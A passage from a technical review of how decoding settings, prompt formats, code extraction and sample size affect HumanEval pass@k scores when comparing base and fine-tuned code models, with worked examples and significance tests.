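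Lowering the temperature reduces the small risk, at each step, of sampling a token that breaks the program. If the model has only two options at each step, and at T = 1 it picks the safe token 99% of the time and the breaking one 1% of the time, lowering the temperature to 0.8 cuts the probability of the breaking token to about 0.3%. Over 50 such steps, the chance of a correct program rises from 61% to 85%. At T = 0.2 the risk is practically zero.

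Longer outputs seem to suffer more from high temperatures. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had Microsoft's Phi-4 write tree-structured expressions as text and measured how many were still correct after being converted back. Between T = 0 and T = 1, accuracy on expressions five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. On expressions two levels deep, which presumably take far fewer tokens, it stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature. Real programs tolerate some changes better than these expressions do, since a different variable name does no harm, but they tolerate other changes less well.

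### The best temperature depends on k

The best temperature for pass@k depends on k. Chen and colleagues tested a range of temperatures on a Codex model with 679 million parameters, with top-p fixed at 0.95. The best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Their explanation is that pass@100 needs only one correct program, so it helps if the 100 attempts differ from each other.

An invented example with one easy and one hard problem shows how this works.

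| | Success rate, easy problem | Success rate, hard problem | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.95 | 0.001 | 47.6% | 54.8% |
| High temperature | 0.80 | 0.02 | 41.0% | 93.4% |

The higher temperature makes the model somewhat less reliable on the easy problem, but this doesn't matter over 100 attempts. On the hard problem, where correct programs are rare, it makes them 20 times as frequent.

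A paper that reports both pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore have measured them at different temperatures, and should state both temperatures. The original paper is not fully clear about which temperature it used for pass@1. Its plot of scores against model size uses 0.2 for pass@1, but the caption of the figure with the main results, including Codex's 28.8%, gives 0.8 for all samples.

### Choosing the temperature on the test problems

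Chen and colleagues also compared Codex with two open models. They tested GPT-Neo at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and GPT-J at 0.2 and 0.8, and reported the best result for each. This favored the open models, because taking the best of several scores on the test problems raises the reported result.

Sampled scores vary from run to run, so the best score from several temperatures is likely to be too high by chance. In *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval 67 times with the same settings, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. If a model had the same true pass@1 at every temperature and its scores varied by that much, the best score from one run at each of three temperatures would be about 1.7 points too high on average. With five temperatures, it would be about 2.3 points too high. Using many samples per problem averages out most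 of the variation and makes this effect very small.

Choosing the temperature that scores best on HumanEval can inflate the score even with unlimited samples, because the best temperature for these 164 problems may not be best for others. This has little effect on a comparison if every model's temperature is chosen the same way. But if someone searches for the best temperature for the fine-tuned model and leaves the base model at a default, the measured gain includes the benefit of the search. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the temperature on other problems, such as those in MBPP, and then running HumanEval once.

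In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and kept the best one for each benchmark. HumanEval has no separate development problems, so they presumably chose the temperature using the same problems they reported scores on. Luck probably inflated their score very little, because they drew 64 samples per problem in each run and repeated the runs.

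### Greedy and sampled pass@1 are different quantities

Because greedy pass@1 depends on a single program per problem, it can disagree with sampled pass@1 even if a researcher draws unlimited samples.

Suppose a model solves a problem if and only if it picks a correct approach early on. On problem A, it picks a correct approach with 60% probability and a wrong one with 40%. On problem B, it picks a wrong approach with 40% probability and each of two correct ones with 30%.

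| | Sampled, T = 1 | Sampled, T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| Problem B | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Mean | 60% | 60% | 50% |

At T = 1, the model solves problems A and B at the same rate. Greedy decoding always solves A and never solves B, because the model's most likely approach to B is wrong, even though its correct approaches together have most of the probability. Lowering the temperature helps only on problems where the most likely approach is correct.

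In practice, greedy decoding usually scores higher than sampling because the model's top choices are right often enough. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy HumanEval scores with the average of 128 sampled runs at T = 1 and a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens. The table shows six of the models tested.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
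| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6% | 84.1% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7% | 48.2% | 19.5 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 64.6% | 49.3% | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5% | 31.8% | 26.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 48.2% | 35.7% | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.8% | 25.9% | 11.9 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct loses 26.7 points when sampling replaces greedy decoding, more than the 22.6 points that CodeLlama-Python-7B gained from training on the OSS-Instruct data. It is 10.3 points ahead of Yi-1.5-6B-Chat with greedy decoding but 3.9 points behind it with sampling. Most HumanEval evaluations that sample use less harsh settings, with a lower temperature or a top-p of about 0.95, which should make the gap between greedy decoding and sampling smaller.

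The gap between greedy and sampled scores has nearly vanished for some stronger models. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) compared greedy decoding with each model's default sampling settings on BigCodeBench (1,140 programming tasks). The default temperature was 1.0 for most models and 0.7 for one, and no score changed by more than 0.18 points, or two tasks. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which has models write code that builds 3D objects, varied the temperature from 0 to 2.0 for three of Google's Gemini 3 models. Results for the largest, Pro, were mostly flat up to 1.5. The smallest, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7 and got worse above 1.0. All three did worst at 2.0.

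Fine-tuning experiments mostly use small models, for which the gap between greedy and sampled scores is still large. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) applied standard fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MBPP and measured 52.7% with greedy decoding and 42.2% at T = 0.8.

Greedy decoding can also do much worse than sampling. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model trained to search a code repository and hand over the relevant files. It found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 at T = 0.9. It handed over a result on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding, compared with 72% when sampling, though the greedy results had slightly higher recall (0.52 against 0.43). HumanEval is a different kind of task, but a tuned model that tends to end its answer early or repeat itself could have a similar problem.

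### Fine-tuning changes the effective temperature

The same temperature, say 0.8, can produce different amounts of randomness in the base model and the fine-tuned model, so testing both at that setting may not be a fair comparison.

Fine-tuning usually sharpens a model's probabilities. Standard training raises the probability of the one answer the dataset gives for each prompt, and after several passes over answers in a uniform style, the model concentrates on that style. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) note that researchers often mention this loss of diversity but have rarely tested it formally. Their tests in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* confirm it across several models and benchmarks. CodeAlpaca's answers all come from one model, so fine-tuning on them probably has the same effect.

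Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except multiply every logit by 1.5. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become 3, 1.5 and 0, and at T = 0.8 the top token's probability would rise from 73.1% to 85.0%. Sampling from the original model at T = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53 would give the same probabilities. The tuned model would have learned nothing about programming, but its sampled pass@1 would probably rise because it would sample unlikely tokens less often. Its greedy score would stay the same because the tokens would keep the same ranking.

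Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured something close to this. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes the model towards sharper probabilities, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same MBPP data. The table shows results for three penalty strengths.

| Penalty | Greedy | Sampled, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| 6 | 53.8% | 51.5% |

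A penalty of 1 raised the score over ordinary fine-tuning by 4.4 points with greedy decoding and 10.1 points with sampling at T = 0.8. A penalty of 6 raised it by only 1.1 points with greedy decoding but by 9.3 points with sampling. Measured only at T = 0.8, the strongly penalised model would have seemed much better at programming than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

The researchers point out that comparing sampled scores at one temperature can't distinguish between two explanations. The sharper model may put less probability on wrong programs in a way the original model couldn't match at any temperature, or it may behave like the original model at a lower temperature. They therefore reported greedy scores in the main part of the paper, even though their theory is about sampled ones.

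Their experiment compares two fine-tuned models, one of them deliberately sharpened. Neither it nor the diversity study gives a figure for CodeAlpaca, where the size of the effect could be quite different. A researcher can check for the effect by measuring the base and tuned models with greedy decoding and at several temperatures. If the base model at T = 0.2 scores close to the tuned model at T = 0.8, most of the apparent gain came from lower randomness, which doesn't require training.

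Sharpening can also make a tuned model look worse than it is. At a fixed temperature, its 100 attempts at a problem are more alike, so pass@100 may fall even if the model could still write the same correct programs at a higher temperature. This makes it harder to use pass@100 to tell whether training enabled the model to solve new problems.

### The number of samples and the token limit

The number of programs sampled per problem, n, affects the precision of the pass@1 estimate but not its expected value. Yadav and colleagues note that the paper on StarCoder, an open code model, used n = 200 for open models and n = 20 for models accessed through a paid API. They used n = 20 throughout their own work.

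The token limit, the maximum length of an answer, can change the expected score. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes the function, the program usually fails and is scored the same as a wrong solution. HumanEval solutions are short, so a limit of a few hundred tokens is enough for a base model that only completes the function. A tuned model that explains its approach before writing code needs more, and a reasoning model may need thousands. A limit that was harmless before fine-tuning can therefore lower the score afterwards. Yadav and colleagues often saw open models' code break off in the middle of a line, though they don't attribute this to the token limit.

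The token limit can also interact with temperature. Greedy decoding may lead to repetition, according to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it never tries a less likely token. In *3DCodeBench*, Gemini 3 Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per task at T = 0 when it worked from text descriptions. With a low limit, such a model would fail tasks it might otherwise have solved. Counting the answers that hit the limit for both the base and the tuned model would show whether this happened.

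### Why greedy runs still differ

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the same model and prompt should always produce the same program. But Ortin cites a study of ChatGPT on 829 programming problems which found that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical code.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A language model adds thousands of numbers to compute each logit. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can swap their order, and everything the model writes after that point may change.

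The order of additions depends partly on what else the machine is doing. Servers save time by processing several prompts together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order of summation according to the shape of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the individual calculations are often perfectly repeatable for a given batch, and that the variation comes from requests landing in different batches. On a shared server, a user's result can depend on how many other people are sending requests. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the difference doesn't come from random numbers.

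*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 copies, the output differed from the solo run from token 58 onwards. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, the output matched the solo run. This shows that batching can change greedy output, but a test of one prompt can't show how often that happens.

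Numerical precision has a large influence on how much greedy scores vary between machines. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16 and almost none in the 32-bit format FP32. This is probably close to a worst case, because reasoning models write very long answers, with many chances for near-ties between tokens, and the competition has few problems. HumanEval answers are much shorter, so a greedy score should vary less, but a change of one or two problems between machines would not be surprising. Running the base and tuned models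 with the same hardware, batch size and precision removes most of the avoidable differences. FP32 removes nearly all of them but is slower and uses more memory.

### Settings in recent papers

There is no standard set of decoding settings. *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of models that write the chip design language Verilog, uses a temperature of 0.6 and describes it as common for code generation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 on recent LeetCode problems and describes 0.6 to 1.0 as the usual range in pass@k research. The table compares these two studies with three HumanEval studies from 2026.

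| Study | Task | Temperature | Top-p | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* | HumanEval | Greedy | Not applicable | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | HumanEval | 0.4 | 0.95 | 64 |
| Ortin | HumanEval | 2.0 | Not stated | 30 or 67 |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeetCode | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| *VeriInteresting* | Verilog | 0.6 | Model's default | 20 |

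Ortin chose a temperature of 2.0 to make the random variation visible. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 82.4% at this setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 93.4%. These scores are surprising because Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct struggled to solve any HumanEval problems at 1.5. Newer models may concentrate more probability on the likeliest tokens, but an unreported setting could also explain the high scores. Ortin ran the Qwen model in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's default top-p or top-k may have excluded unlikely tokens that the model would otherwise have sampled at a high temperature. Ortin's reporting checklist includes the temperature and any other parameters that may affect the output, but the table of settings lists only the temperature.

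Researchers can't always control these settings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's interface did not accept temperature and top-p together, so the Claude models ran with temperature only, and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither. The token limit was 4,096 for most models but 16,384 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can choose every setting for open models such as Llama or Qwen, which most fine-tuning experiments use, because they run these models themselves.

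## How do the prompt format and the extraction of code change the score?

HumanEval gives a model the beginning of a function to complete, while CodeAlpaca trains a model to answer requests. The two tasks lead to outputs in different formats, so a harness designed for one can fail correct programs written for the other.

### One problem in two forms

HumanEval/23 is among the shortest problems. This is its prompt, with one of the two examples left out:

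```
def strlen(string: str) -> int:
    """ Return length of given string
    >>> strlen('abc')
    3
    """
```

The correct output is one line, four spaces followed by `return len(string)`.

CodeAlpaca's examples reach the model in Stanford's Alpaca template, which Ecosyste.ms' copy of the Stanford README gives in full. Two fixed sentences announce an instruction and ask for a suitable response. Then comes the heading `### Instruction:` with the task, and the heading `### Response:`, after which the model's answer begins. (Examples with an input have the heading `### Input:` in between.) As an instruction, the same problem could look like this:

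```
Write a function strlen(string: str) -> int to solve the following problem:
Return length of given string
>>> strlen('abc')
3
```

A model trained to answer requests often writes the whole function, starting from `def`. It may also add an introductory sentence, an explanation, and code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark code in Markdown. This answer would satisfy a person, but a program written to accept only a function body may be unable to run it.

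### How a correct program can fail

OpenAI's human-eval package scores answers that the user has already generated. For each answer, it joins the prompt, the model's output, the tests and a line that calls `check`, then runs the result as a single Python program. If any part of the program is not valid Python, the problem counts as unsolved.

| What the model does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds an explanation in English | Syntax error |
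| Puts the code in a code fence | Syntax error |
| Starts the body without indentation | Syntax error, because `return` is outside the function |
| Calls the function `string_length` | The tests call `strlen`, which has only a docstring and returns `None` |
| Repeats the whole function correctly | The program passes, because the second definition replaces the first |

Indentation can be wrong even when the model wrote it correctly, because some software strips spaces from the start of an answer. The first line of the function body then loses its indentation while the other lines keep theirs.

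Some harnesses discard the prompt and run only the code in the model's answer. This avoids the indentation problem but can leave out imports. Many HumanEval prompts import `List`, and a model that repeats the signature may not repeat the import. In Python versions before 3.14, a signature containing `List[float]` then causes an error. The cipher problem described earlier can fail similarly, because its tests call the encoding function supplied in the prompt. A harness can prevent both errors by putting the prompt's imports and helper functions before the extracted code.

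Code extraction is unreliable if it only removes code fences. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a study of translation between programming languages, found that some models put a remark before the code, which a simple fence remover leaves in place. A more flexible, multi-step procedure gave the highest measured accuracy for every model.

### The Codex stop sequences

Base models, by contrast, write valid code but don't stop. After completing a function called `return1`, a base model may write `return2`, `return3` and so on until it reaches the token limit in the middle of a line. The incomplete last line makes the whole file invalid.

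Chen and colleagues therefore stopped generation as soon as Codex produced one of five strings: `\nclass`, `\ndef`, `\n#`, `\nif` or `\nprint`. Each string begins with a line break (`\n`) and matches a line that starts at the left margin. Such a line is normally outside the function, because the body of a Python function is indented.

Suppose a tuned model answers the `strlen` problem with "Here is the function:", an opening code fence, and then a line starting with `def strlen`. The line break and `def` match the stop sequence `\ndef`, so generation ends there. The harness receives a sentence and a fence but no code, even though the model was about to write a correct function. An answer without the sentence and the fence can also fail if it has an import or a blank line before `def`.

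Stop sequences can also hurt a base model. If the model defines a helper function below the main one, `\ndef` cuts the helper off, and the main function fails when it calls the helper. For a model trained on CodeAlpaca, `\n#` usefully stops generation when the model has finished its answer and begins to invent another `### Instruction:`, but it also stops generation when the model puts a comment line above its function.

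### What the main harnesses do

The BigCode harness, which many papers on open code models use, has separate tasks for the two prompt formats. According to NVIDIA's *BigCode Evaluations*, `humaneval` needs an interface that continues raw text, while `humaneval_instruct` needs a chat interface. Software from the chip company Cerebras includes a version of the harness with a setting for the markers that a particular model uses around an instruction. BigCode's stop sequences include a code fence at the start of a line. This is useful after a finished function, but it cuts off an answer before its code if an introductory sentence precedes the fence.

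EvalPlus prompts chat models for a self-contained script in a Markdown code block. *Eval*, a set of HumanEval prompts on Hugging Face, uses the same request. For open models, EvalPlus also writes the opening fence so that the model continues with code. Its clean-up tool then keeps only the required function and the definitions it depends on.

The fourth common harness, lm-evaluation-harness, has a plain task and an instruct variant. The instruct variant supplies the beginning of the answer for the model to complete, which may not work with every provider's interface. A copy of the task's README, *HumanEval*, lists three corrections to this variant between March and August 2025: a typo in the supplied beginning, a bug in locating the code block, and a stray space. The release notes of LM Evaluation Harness describe an older bug in version 0.4.0, which mishandled stop sequences and sometimes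 cut answers off too early. The same answers may therefore have received different scores in two papers that name the same harness, so the harness version has to stay fixed too.

The software that runs the model also affects the score. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that inference programs differ in how they fill in chat templates, split text into tokens and process outputs. It attributes a score to the model, the prompt, the harness and possibly the computing environment together.

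### Instruction versions of HumanEval

CodeParrot's 2023 dataset InstructHumanEval rewrites all 164 prompts as instructions in the form shown above for `strlen`. In the first of its two modes, the prompt gives the instruction and then starts the model's answer with the necessary imports and the function's signature, so the model only has to write the body. In the second, the model writes the whole function, and the harness searches the answer for the function's name and adds the imports. This is closer to ordinary use, but a model fails if it renames the function.

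*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar version called HumanEvalSynthesize. Its prompts also include the beginning of the function after the instruction, so that the model completes it directly and the harness doesn't have to find the function in a longer answer. For WizardCoder, which expects the Alpaca template, the signature and docstring come right after `### Response:`. This prevents most of the failures in the table above, because the next thing the model writes should be part of the function body. GPT-4 would not continue from a given start, so its prompts left out the beginning of the function.

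### How much the score moves

*dQwen3.5* (2026) retested four published diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. Over 18 comparisons on several benchmarks, the median difference from the published score was about two points. On HumanEval, Dream-Coder-7B came within one problem of its published score, but Dream-7B scored 44.5%, 22 problems below its published 57.9%. *dQwen3.5* attributes this gap to different generation or post-processing choices.

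An earlier paper, *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025), found that Dream-7B's raw HumanEval output scored about 8% lower than the published result because some answers were in code blocks. Extracting the functions reduced the gap to less than 2%. Code fences may therefore explain part of the 13-point gap in *dQwen3.5*, though that study also used its own decoding scheme.

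In *Can't reproduce the results on Humaneval*, JingyaoLi describes testing the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama Instruct with two methods and getting 22% and 25%, compared with a reported 35%. In one method, the script prompted the model to fill a gap before a fixed last line, `return result`. The model could pass only if it stored its answer in a variable named `result`, either by chance or because the last line was in the prompt.

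The wording of the prompt can affect the score even when the harness tries to extract code from every format. Jadhav and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 prompts each. The prompts combined three output formats (free-form code, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency. The most urgent prompts described a production outage and threatened the model with losing its job.

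| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 84.8% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 87.8% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.5% | 90.2% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.7 |

Some of each range is luck, since it compares the best and worst of 27 results. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between GPT-4o's 87.8% and 75.0%. Going by the odds ratio in the paper, GPT-4o solved 25 problems with the better prompt that it failed with the worse one, and only four the other way around.

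o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored a suspiciously low 59.8% on the plainest prompt, which asked for free-form code with no persona or urgency. It averaged about 88% with JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format complements the model's hidden reasoning. That doesn't explain why the model scored at least 77% on every other prompt, including those that still asked for free-form code and only added a persona or some urgency. Neither addition gives any information about the problem. It seems more likely that they changed the layout of the answers, and that the harness failed to extract some correct programs from answers to the plainest prompt. The study recorded how it extracted each answer but doesn't report how many extractions failed, so this is a guess.

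Extraction can have effects of that size. In the JSON condition, some models escaped the line breaks in their code twice, so the code arrived as one long line containing the characters `\n`. Pass rates were close to zero until the harness corrected for this.

Some changes to the prompt have little or no detectable effect on the score. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) varied the general instructions given to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and found no statistically significant differences between the prompts with greedy decoding. In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, the persona changed the score by less than two points on average for each of the four non-reasoning models.

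### When a gain is a gain in format

Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder on several instruction datasets. One contained 8,587 chat dialogues, of which only about 215 (2.5%) included code. Training on it raised StarCoder's HumanEval score from 33.6% to 46.4%. Training on 5,003 coding instructions that StarCoder had generated itself raised the score to only 43.0%.

StarCoder can't have learned much programming from a few hundred pieces of code in chat dialogues, so most of the 12.8-point gain probably came from better use of its existing knowledge. The test format may also have contributed, because the base model received only the plain HumanEval prompt, while the tuned models also received an explicit instruction. A similar gain after training on CodeAlpaca therefore doesn't show that the model learned to program from its examples.

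The prompt format can even reverse the result of a comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues also inserted bugs into the HumanEval solutions and asked models to fix them. StarCoder's original training data had included GitHub commits, laid out as the old code, a message and the new code. They tested StarCoder with both this layout and an ordinary instruction, and compared it with OctoCoder, their instruction-tuned version of it.

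| Task | StarCoder, instruction | StarCoder, commit layout | OctoCoder, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug, given the tests | 8.7% | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| Fix a bug, given the docstring | 41.7% | 58.8% | 53.8% |

The untuned model fixes bugs better than OctoCoder on both tasks when its prompt uses a format from its training data. When both models are given instructions instead, OctoCoder scores 21.7 points higher on the first task and 12.1 points higher on the second. The 21.7-point gain is therefore a badly misleading measure of how much the model learned about fixing bugs from tuning, although OctoCoder is easier to use because people can ask it for things in plain language.

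### When a loss is an extraction failure

The error can also hide a gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a base model solves 60 problems and the tuned version writes correct programs for 75. If a fifth of those 75 programs are in code fences and the harness runs the raw output, 15 of them fail. The tuned model also scores 60, so the training appears to have had no effect.

A comparison can be unfair even when both models' output gets the same post-processing. *From Output to Evaluation* (2025) used a version of HumanEval in which the model fills a gap in a function. Post-processing raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 23.5% to 30.0%, partly by removing code that repeated the text around the gap. Models fine-tuned on this kind of task produced output that mostly fitted the gap already. The same post-processing lowered their accuracy when the gap was one or more whole lines,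 but still raised it when the gap began and ended at random points.

### Controls

The most useful control is to test both models in both formats. The following scores are invented.

| | Plain completion | Alpaca template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% | 20% |
| Tuned model | 39% | 45% |

Testing both models with the Alpaca template would show a gain of 25 points, while testing both with plain completion would show a gain of 1 point. Comparing each model in its better format gives a gain of 7 points, which is a more reasonable estimate of what the training added. The other 18 points in the first comparison come from the base model scoring lower with the template than with plain completion.

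As a second control, the researcher can put two or three solved requests, in the same template, before each problem given to the base model. These examples should not come from HumanEval. The base model can then imitate the format without any change to its weights, and if its score rises close to the tuned model's, the training mostly taught format. A small remaining gap is harder to interpret, because examples can also confuse a model. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 on Java tasks dropped to 14.35% when the prompt included examples but little other guidance.

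A third control, suggested by the chat dialogues in *OctoPack*, is to train a copy of the base model on a similar number of instructions that contain almost no code. If this copy improves as much as the one trained on CodeAlpaca, CodeAlpaca's coding content made little difference to the score.

Researchers should also count the answers that fail before the tests can check them because they contain no code, have a syntax error, or lack the required function. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) applies the same extraction procedure to every model. It takes the longest Python code block that parses. If there is none, it takes the longest block of any other kind that parses, and then tries unfinished blocks and answers without fences. If it can't extract any code, it counts the answer as empty.

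A high number of parse failures can come from the model rather than the harness. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) investigated a trained model whose code parsed in only 33.10% of samples, compared with 99.60% for the base model. Accepting any code block that parsed, rather than just the last one, raised the figure to only 33.12%. Of the 36,051 samples that failed, 98.6% had an extra closing bracket and just one looked cut off, so the training had damaged the model's code. If most of the errors had been stray sentences or unclosed fences, the researchers would have had to fix the harness and rescore the same answers.

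## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores have a wide margin of error. If a model passes a share p of the problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / 164)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems. For a score of 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, it is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. It is 3.6 points for a score of 30% and 2.3 points for a score of 90%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true value from 42% to 58%.

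When two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Near 50%, the standard error of the difference is therefore √2 × 3.9 = 5.5 points, and a difference must exceed about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) The 22.6 points that CodeLlama-Python-7B gained from the OSS-Instruct data easily pass this test, but ProLand's 6.1-point lead over the standard optimiser does not. The test is stricter than necessary because it treats the scores as independent, even though both models answer the same problems.

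### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from drawing another answer from the same model to the same problem. Data noise comes from drawing another set of problems. If the model solves problem i with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of (p_i − p̄)² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

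The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the data variance, which is large when some problems are much harder than others. The second is the prediction variance, which is large when the model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on the next. For the three problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the total is 0.230, of which 0.151 is data variance and 0.079 is prediction variance. Reducing the data variance would require more problems, because more samples per problem would shrink only the prediction variance.

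Even if a model always gives the same answers, its score has data noise, which is variation due to the choice of questions. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across random sets of questions, so a gap of two is unremarkable.

Greedy decoding therefore doesn't make a score a more precise measure of ability. Each p_i becomes 0 or 1, so the prediction variance disappears and all of p̄(1 − p̄) becomes data variance. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that repeating a deterministic evaluation gives a standard deviation of zero, which doesn't measure the uncertainty in the mean. On CRUXEval, another code benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise hardly changed.

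### Why pairing helps

A base model and its tuned version take the same test, and problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If A and B are their results on a problem, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to solve the same problems. A set of problems that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of this effect. The table shows Wang's estimates for typical pairs of models that score about 50% on HumanEval.

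| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With one answer per problem, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of a single score. Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same success rate on any given problem, and that these rates follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), with most problems either easy or hard. Half of each score's variance is then data noise and half is prediction noise. The data noise cancels in the difference, and the two halves of prediction noise add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one score. Averaging over many answers per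 problem would remove the prediction noise as well. In reality, models differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them, so 1 to 2 points of standard error remain after averaging.

A tuned model usually resembles its base model more than an unrelated one, so a smaller difference than the table suggests may be meaningful in a before-and-after comparison.

A drawback of averaging in fine-tuning experiments is that, with enough samples, even a consistent one-point gain becomes statistically significant, including one that comes only from sharper token probabilities. Wang warns about changes that affect sharpness for this reason.

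### A before-and-after example

Suppose a researcher tests a base model and its tuned version with greedy decoding and gets these results:

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 60 | 10 |
| Base model fails | 20 | 74 |

The base model solves 70 problems (42.7%) and the tuned model solves 80 (48.8%), a rise of 6.1 percentage points. The tuned model solves 20 problems that the base model failed, but fails 10 that the base model solved.

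The paired standard error is calculated by scoring each problem +1 if only the tuned model solved it, −1 if only the base model did, and 0 if the result didn't change. The mean score is 10/164, or 0.061. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, or 30/164 − (10/164)² = 0.179. The standard error is √(0.179/164) = 0.033, or 3.3 points, compared with 5.5 points for an unpaired comparison of the same scores. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to 12.6 points.

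The exact sign test, which is the same as the exact McNemar test for pass-or-fail results, uses only the 30 problems whose result changed. If the two models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses is 0.049. The test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability and gives p = 0.10.

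The gain divided by its standard error is 1.84, which gives a smaller p-value, 0.065, under the normal curve. That curve is continuous, but gains come in whole problems, and correcting for this raises the p-value back to 0.10. The Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 results changed and the corrected approximation otherwise.

This experiment is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no improvement and a gain of 12 points, so p = 0.10 is not evidence that the training failed. Reporting the one-sided p-value of 0.049 after seeing the score rise would be wrong, since fine-tuning can also lower a score. The 0.05 threshold doesn't deserve too much weight either, since 21 gains and 9 losses would give p = 0.04.

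The same rise of ten problems can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many results changed:

| Problems gained | Problems lost | Standard error | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2.2 points | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 points | 0.10 |
| 35 | 25 | 4.7 points | 0.25 |

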